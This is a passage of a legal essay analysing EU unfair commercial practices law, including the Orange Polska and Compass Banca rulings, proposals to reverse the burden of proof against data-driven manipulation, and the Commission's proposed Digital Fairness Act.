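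Helberger and colleagues see in this reasoning a hint that the Court might accept a structural kind of undue influence. The hint is weak because the CJEU decided the case on the blacklist and expressly declined to examine the general rules on aggressive practices. The ruling may be more useful for showing how the blacklist could apply to digital services. An app that switches on a paid feature by default and bills for it looks very much like those SIM cards, so the blacklist offers slightly more protection than Helberger and colleagues suggest. It offers less when the consumer provides only data and no money.

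The main obstacle is *Orange Polska*, decided in June 2019. A Polish telecoms company let customers order online or by telephone and then sent a courier with the contract, which they had to sign in his presence. Hacker and Kas (2019), in *European Union Litigation*, explain that the Court did not regard this as aggressive in itself, even if a customer had not seen the terms beforehand. Undue influence requires a degree of pressure that forcibly conditions the consumer's will. The trader or its courier must do something more, such as warn that the offer will be worse later, or say that the courier's employer will mark him down if the customer refuses to sign.

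Some consumer lawyers criticised the Court's interpretation. The blog post *ECJ in Orange Polska* (2019) calls it restrictive and objects that the Court did not explain how much pressure a consumer should be able to withstand. Hacker and Kas note that the Court recited the average consumer standard, but this does not answer the question.

The ruling is awkward for a structural theory because digital asymmetry exists before the trader says anything, and a consumer may never notice it, let alone feel uncomfortable. Micklitz and his co-authors also worry about Article 9(c), which refers to a trader exploiting a misfortune or circumstance "of which the trader is aware". Many traders use software developed by others and may not know what it exploits. They reply that Article 8 covers practices that impair free choice or are "likely" to do so, and that the more detailed provisions cannot override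 it. They conclude that the likely impact of structural asymmetry should be enough.

I don't think the wording supports this.

In Article 8, "likely" describes the effect of a practice on the consumer's freedom. A claimant who shows a likely effect must still show that the trader would bring it about by harassment, coercion or undue influence. However, the BEUC report is too pessimistic about awareness. Only one of the factors listed in Article 9 involves awareness, and a court could rely on others, such as the timing or persistence of a practice.

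The authors concede that, as the law stands, structural asymmetry is only a "first building block" to which a claimant must add something. They ask, with some exasperation, what could impair a consumer more than a structure she has no defence against. But the examples in *Orange Polska* apply quite well online. A countdown timer that threatens a higher price resembles the warning that a later offer will be worse. The health app's message at eleven at night, telling a tired user that her progress is at risk, might also count as pressure. Courts can therefore reach many of the practices that worry the authors by treating the asymmetry as the position of power and the timer or the message as the pressure. This approach also leaves the bookseller free to send its email about the next volume.

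### Compass Banca and the average consumer

A claimant must still show an effect on the average consumer, and critics had complained for years that this reasonably observant person was little like real people. The Court addressed the criticism in November 2024 in *Compass Banca* (CJEU, *Sag C-646/22* (2024), Danish text). The lender in that case offered consumers a personal loan together with an unrelated insurance product, with no time for reflection between the two signatures. The Court called this practice "framing", which, as the blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) points out, is normally the name of a cognitive bias.

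Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, describe the ruling as a cautious update. Cognitive biases and other constraints may impair the average consumer's capacity to decide. But in their summary of the ruling, biases alone do not make a practice unfair. It must be "duly established" that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the particular situation.

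This partly helps the report's argument. If an average consumer can have biases, a claimant need not show that healthy adults are vulnerable under the directive before arguing that a trader took advantage of them. But the Court again asked for specifics. General research showing that everyone is susceptible to framing or time pressure will not be enough, and the trader usually holds the details of what its software did to customers.

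The ruling is more encouraging on remedies. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2024), a summary of the judgment, EU insurance law does not prevent an authority from acting against framing it regards as aggressive or unfair. The authority can require a waiting period between the two signatures, unless another measure would work as well and restrict the business less. A waiting period changes the setting in which people choose without giving them new information, and this kind of remedy follows from the report's theory.

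### Professional diligence

If a claim of undue influence fails, Helberger and colleagues fall back on professional diligence, the general test in Article 5. This test does not require a claimant to prove pressure or a position of power. It also suits cases where a trader has built up influence over its customers but not yet abused it, because a court can ask what precautions a careful trader would have taken.

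Micklitz and his co-authors suggest that diligence could require audits of the technology and duties of care that continue after the sale, when much of the data collection takes place. For example, the retailer with the countdown timer might have to check whether customers who buy at midnight return more goods or complain more often, instead of looking only at sales. It could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors do no better, because the definition of diligence refers to good faith as well as honest market practice.

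The trader would also be responsible for software it had bought. Philipp Hacker, one of the lawyers who analysed *Orange Polska*, would hold such a trader liable only if it controlled the breach or should have known about it. Helberger and colleagues disagree, because the UCPD prohibits unfair practices regardless of fault. Their position seems right for an order to stop a practice, which a consumer organisation can obtain without proving fault.

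They are less convincing when they suppose that a trader who takes no precautions also distorts consumers' behaviour, or is likely to. Article 5 makes distortion a separate condition, and a careless trader's software may do no harm. The authors also acknowledge that the CJEU has said little about what diligence requires, and that auditors would need to know what to look for. They cite the PIP breast implant scandal as a warning about relying on private certification. New entries on the blacklist could supply the missing standard, or businesses, regulators and consumer organisations could design one together.

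## Reversing the burden of proof, and what became of the proposals

A consumer organisation can be right about the law and still lose its case, because most of the evidence is on the trader's servers. Helberger and colleagues therefore want courts to presume that a data exploitation strategy is unfair until the trader shows that it complies with the law. The trader could do so with an impact assessment or a report from an accredited auditor. They say this reversal would make it feasible to enforce the UCPD, which it otherwise would not be. They cite Lauren Willis, an American law professor who argued in 2020 that online designs change too fast and vary too much between customers for enforcers to prove deception in the usual way.

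The factual premise is sound. A researcher can open test accounts with the clothing retailer and record which accounts are shown the countdown timer, but she cannot see the rule that produced it or the results of the retailer's earlier tests. This secrecy is a good reason to make the trader disclose what it knows, but a weaker reason to make it lose if the judge still cannot decide after full disclosure.

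Lawyers distinguish the burden of argumentation, which determines who must put specific facts before the court, from the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a disputed fact remains unproved. The two can fall on different parties. German courts, for example, sometimes require a defendant to explain events that only the defendant could know about, while the claimant must still prove its case.

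### The health app in court

Suppose a consumer organisation sues the provider of the health app. Forty users have sent the organisation screenshots of annual subscription offers that arrived around eleven at night, and most say they had just missed a target. The organisation alleges that the provider's software times the offers for these moments because tired and disappointed people buy more.

Under the ordinary rule, the organisation must prove this. The provider replies that it sends offers throughout the evening and that people who missed a target were more likely to complain. Forty screenshots from people who chose to write in cannot rule out that explanation, so the judge remains unsure and the organisation loses.

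If only the burden of argumentation shifts, the provider must explain how its software times the offers. It might produce a technical description showing that the software uses past purchases, the time of day and recent activity in the app. The organisation then knows what to challenge and can ask an expert whether "recent activity" includes missed targets, but it still loses if the expert cannot tell.

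If the burden of proof is reversed, the provider loses when the expert cannot tell. To avoid that, it would have to produce records of when it sent offers and to whom, or an audit comparing users who missed a target with users who did not. A provider that expected to face this rule would keep such records from the start. This may be the best argument for the reversal, since most traders will never be sued, but all would have a reason to check what their software does.

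But the records might show that the software does favour users who have missed a target, and that these users cancel no more often than anyone else. The judge would then have all the facts, but still could not use a rule about proof to decide whether the practice is fair.

### Models in existing law

Micklitz and his co-authors say that the reversal can be derived from existing law. Their first model is the UCTD, which fits their comparison between data practices and standard contract terms. Under Article 3(2), a business that claims to have negotiated a standard term individually must prove it. This reversal is narrow because it concerns only whether the customer had any influence on the term. The article does not presume that the term is unfair. Courts manage without such a presumption because they can read the term, but they cannot read the software behind an app.

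Discrimination law is a better model. A claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. The closest precedent is the 1989 *Danfoss* case, in which a Danish employer paid individual supplements under criteria that its staff could not discover. The women earned nearly 7% less than the men on average. The Court of Justice held that where a pay system is wholly opaque and women in a fairly large group earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Much of this carries over to a trader with secret software and many customers. But the Danish union had to show the pay gap first, whereas the authors would presume unfairness from the structure itself. In the health-app case, the equivalent evidence might be a survey showing that users who missed a target received far more late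 offers than others.

The third model is the GDPR. A company that plans to process personal data in a way likely to create high risks must first assess those risks and the measures that would reduce them. More generally, companies must be able to show that they comply with the GDPR. In December 2023, the Court of Justice relied on this duty in a case about hackers who had stolen data from the Bulgarian tax agency. It held that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate. The ruling supports the idea that whoever runs a complex system should account for it, but it rests on the wording of the GDPR, and the UCPD has no comparable provision.

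The UCPD does not support such a reversal, since recital 21 leaves the burden of proof to national law. The directive does allow courts to require a trader to substantiate its factual claims, and to treat them as false if it cannot. If a shop's website warns that only two suitcases are left, a judge can demand the stock records. But this power covers only what the trader told the customer, not why the software showed the warning to him and not to his neighbour. The authors themselves find no sign in the Court's case law that it would support a general reversal.

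National parliaments could not safely introduce a presumption against data exploitation strategies either, because it would face the same objection as a Belgian rule that the Court rejected in 2009. That rule treated combined offers, such as fuel with free breakdown cover, as unlawful unless an exception applied. Such offers were not on the blacklist, so national law could not presume them unlawful regardless of the circumstances. The report makes a reasonable case that EU legislators should reverse the burden of proof, but its claim that the law already permits this is much less convincing.

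The authors also take a subtler route, based on the German concept of *Normtatsachen*. These are general facts about the world that a court needs in order to interpret or develop a rule, and American lawyers call them legislative facts. One example is whether people buy more hastily when they see a countdown. Whether a particular provider sent a particular user an offer after she missed her target is instead a fact about one case. If courts must investigate general facts themselves, a consumer organisation does not have to prove again in every lawsuit how digital choice architectures work.

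This would save claimants considerable expense without requiring a presumption against anybody. But in *Compass Banca*, the Court asked for proof that the practice distorted behaviour in the particular situation, and general research on late-night decisions does not show what the health app did. Judges may also misread the research, and the findings on personalised persuasion are mixed enough for two courts to reach opposite conclusions.

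### What would count as fair?

A trader can rebut a presumption of unfairness only if it knows what fairness requires, and the standard of professional diligence is too vague to make that clear. Helberger and colleagues therefore propose five new entries for the UCPD's blacklist, and they want businesses, public authorities and consumer organisations to design further rules together.

New blacklist entries would give everyone certainty and spare claimants the average consumer test. They would not replace the reversal of the burden of proof, because the claimant would still have to prove that the trader did what the entry forbids. That is easy when the practice is visible on the screen, but difficult when the trader selects which people see an ordinary offer.

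Co-design could produce more detailed standards, perhaps specifying which tests a subscription service should run before it lets software decide when to make customers offers. However, only the businesses would know how their systems work, so unless the authorities could demand data, the negotiations would suffer from the same asymmetry that the rules are meant to correct.

The reversal would also apply too widely. Under the report's broad definition, even the bookseller with his emails has a data exploitation strategy, and it would be absurd to make him commission an audit or to presume that he acts unfairly. The reversal needs a trigger, such as a minimum size, a type of practice or some initial evidence. BEUC seems to have recognised this. Its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls for businesses to prove compliance "if consumers signal potential misconduct", which is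 closer to discrimination law than to a standing presumption. The checklist doesn't specify how strong the signal must be.

### From the report to the Commission

In December 2021, Helberger, Micklitz and Rott published *The Regulatory Gap* as an addendum to the report. By then the Commission had proposed the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and other intermediaries. The addendum argued that these laws would leave a gap for consumer law to fill.

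That same month, the Commission issued new guidance on the UCPD, parts of which closely resemble the report. The Commission said that vulnerability can depend on context and is not limited to the traits listed in Article 5(3). It also accepted that if a practice is highly personalised, a court may assess it from the standpoint of the one person subjected to it. That would remove the need to find an average member of a group of one. However, the guidance does not bind courts. Nor does the similarity show that the report caused the change, since other scholars had made related points for years.

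BEUC published a second report, *Digital Fairness for Consumers*, in 2024, which Micklitz again co-wrote. Its title took up a phrase the Commission was already using for its review of consumer law, the Fitness Check on digital fairness. The Commission consulted on five general measures for that review, including "fairness by design". Another, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, was a reversal of the burden of proof where evidence of wrongdoing is disproportionately hard to obtain. A reversal was therefore an official option within two years of the 2021 report.

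The European Commission completed the Fitness Check in October 2024. According to its summary in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the UCPD, the UCTD and the Consumer Rights Directive were still necessary and their reliance on broad principles had worked well, but gaps and legal uncertainties remained. The report had gone further, arguing that the UCPD needed rethinking from its foundations. Supporters of this stronger view kept pressing it, and in May 2026 a policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) argued that acknowledging structural digital asymmetry "also necessitates reversing the burden of proof". "Necessitates" is too strong, because a legislator who acknowledges the asymmetry could instead require disclosure or give regulators better powers to investigate.

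### Vulnerability and proof in the proposed act

The Digital Fairness Act that the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 changes the definition of vulnerability. The new Article 5(3) refers to "disability, age, credulity" and to any specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as belonging to a category.

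Micklitz and his co-authors argued for exactly that in 2021, but the requirement of gravity limits it considerably. A recent bereavement would probably qualify, but it is doubtful that a missed step target or being tired at midnight would. The wording comes from the UCPD's list of factors for aggressive practices, and it appears narrower than the Commission's own 2021 guidance, which had no such threshold. The proposal thus treats vulnerability as situational but still exceptional, whereas BEUC had asked in its checklist for the average consumer to be redefined to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online.

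The proposal's rules on personalisation also go less far than the report. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the Commission's impact assessment preferred a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general. Article 12 bans only advertising based on profiling minors or on sensitive data, such as health data. Article 13 restricts harmful personalised prices, but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. If a retailer's software identified tired customers without alerting staff, the retailer could claim not to have known that they were vulnerable.

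It therefore matters who must prove what the trader knew. Elisa Rudolph, a lawyer for the German e-commerce association bevh, complains that traders will have to prove they did not know that a target group included people in need of protection at the time (APA-OTS, *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel*, 2026). This is an opponent's interpretation. If it is correct, the proposal reverses the burden of proof only for the trader's knowledge, which is much less than presuming that a whole data exploitation strategy is unfair. The reversal would still be sensible, because nobody else has the trader's records.

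The proposal also reduces what claimants have to prove. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a breach of any of the new digital rules is unfair in itself, so claimants need not show a lack of diligence or an effect on the average consumer. These rules include a general ban on interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Helberger and colleagues had warned against the word "manipulation" because it implies intent, but the test here is an interface's likely effect. The Commission would also gain powers to investigate certain cross-border infringements itself and to fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. An investigator who can demand the health app's records has less need of a presumption than a consumer organisation that has only screenshots.

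The blacklist would gain ten entries on digital design, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. A customer can photograph most of these. The Commission could add further designs without new legislation. The report's co-design process was also meant to make this possible, but here the Commission would decide. Sibony and colleagues would extend this power to the entire blacklist, because unfair practices also change offline.

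### Supporters and opponents

BEUC backed the proposal the day before its publication. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) calls for clear red lines where websites exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but does not mention the burden of proof.

Digital rights campaigners were less satisfied. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that people must still protect themselves. The proposal largely requires an off switch for addictive features such as autoplay and streaks. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Yet in its own consultation, 58% of those who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that consumers opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of the cookie banner, and the evidence on consent that Helberger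 and colleagues gathered in 2021 suggests this fear is justified.

A similar doubt applies to the rules for AI agents that buy on a consumer's behalf. If a merchant pays the agent's provider for proposing a purchase, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, even if she has told it to act alone. Legal 500 describes this as a duty of loyalty. But labelling made no significant difference in the bookselling experiment. Asking for confirmation may work better than a label, since it interrupts the purchase, but the experiment gives no reason to rely on the disclosure.

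Industry most often objects that new rules would duplicate existing law. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek 2025) reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission's consultation that existing law already covers the harms. The trade association Bitkom (2026) sees added bureaucracy and wants authorities to enforce the laws they have. The objection is partly right, and Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that consumer law often prohibits deceptive design already. But a 2022 study for the Commission found at least one dark pattern, a design that steers users against their interests, on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. Calling for enforcement is a weak answer if authorities have found the existing rules too hard to enforce.

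The DSA does not close the gap either. Its ban on deceptive interfaces excludes practices that the UCPD or the GDPR covers, and it applies only to online platforms, so it does not cover a shop that sells only its own clothes. The law professor Christoph Busch, one of four experts quoted in Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, thinks that the proposal covers what the DSA and the AI Act leave out and fits well with existing law. He also criticises a loophole. Under the proposal, a free trial would become a paid contract only if the customer expressly agreed at the end, but a health app could avoid this rule by charging one euro for the trial.

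Before the proposal appeared, the law firm Freshfields argued that detailed design rules would go out of date and discourage experiments, which are how digital services improve. This is a fair criticism of long blacklists, but a weaker one of the reversed burden of proof, which would let a trader design its app however it liked as long as it could show that the results were fair.

According to Seyfferth (2026), in *Digitale Fairness*, the Commission estimates that the proposal would cost businesses €678 million a year and prevent consumer losses of €13.7 billion, about twenty times as much. The second figure includes the value of people's time, which is hard to price, and both come from the institution that wants the law. Neither figure covers the cost of a general presumption of unfairness, which would affect small traders most.

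The privacy objection uses a concern behind the proposals to argue against them, since bevh suggests that a trader would have to find out who is bereaved, ill or in debt to avoid targeting vulnerable people. The Commission answers that traders need not process additional data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. That protects privacy, but it also rewards traders for not checking whether customers are vulnerable. The audits that Helberger and colleagues propose could avoid both problems, because the clothing retailer can compare the return rates of purchases made at midnight and at noon without learning why any particular customer was shopping at midnight.
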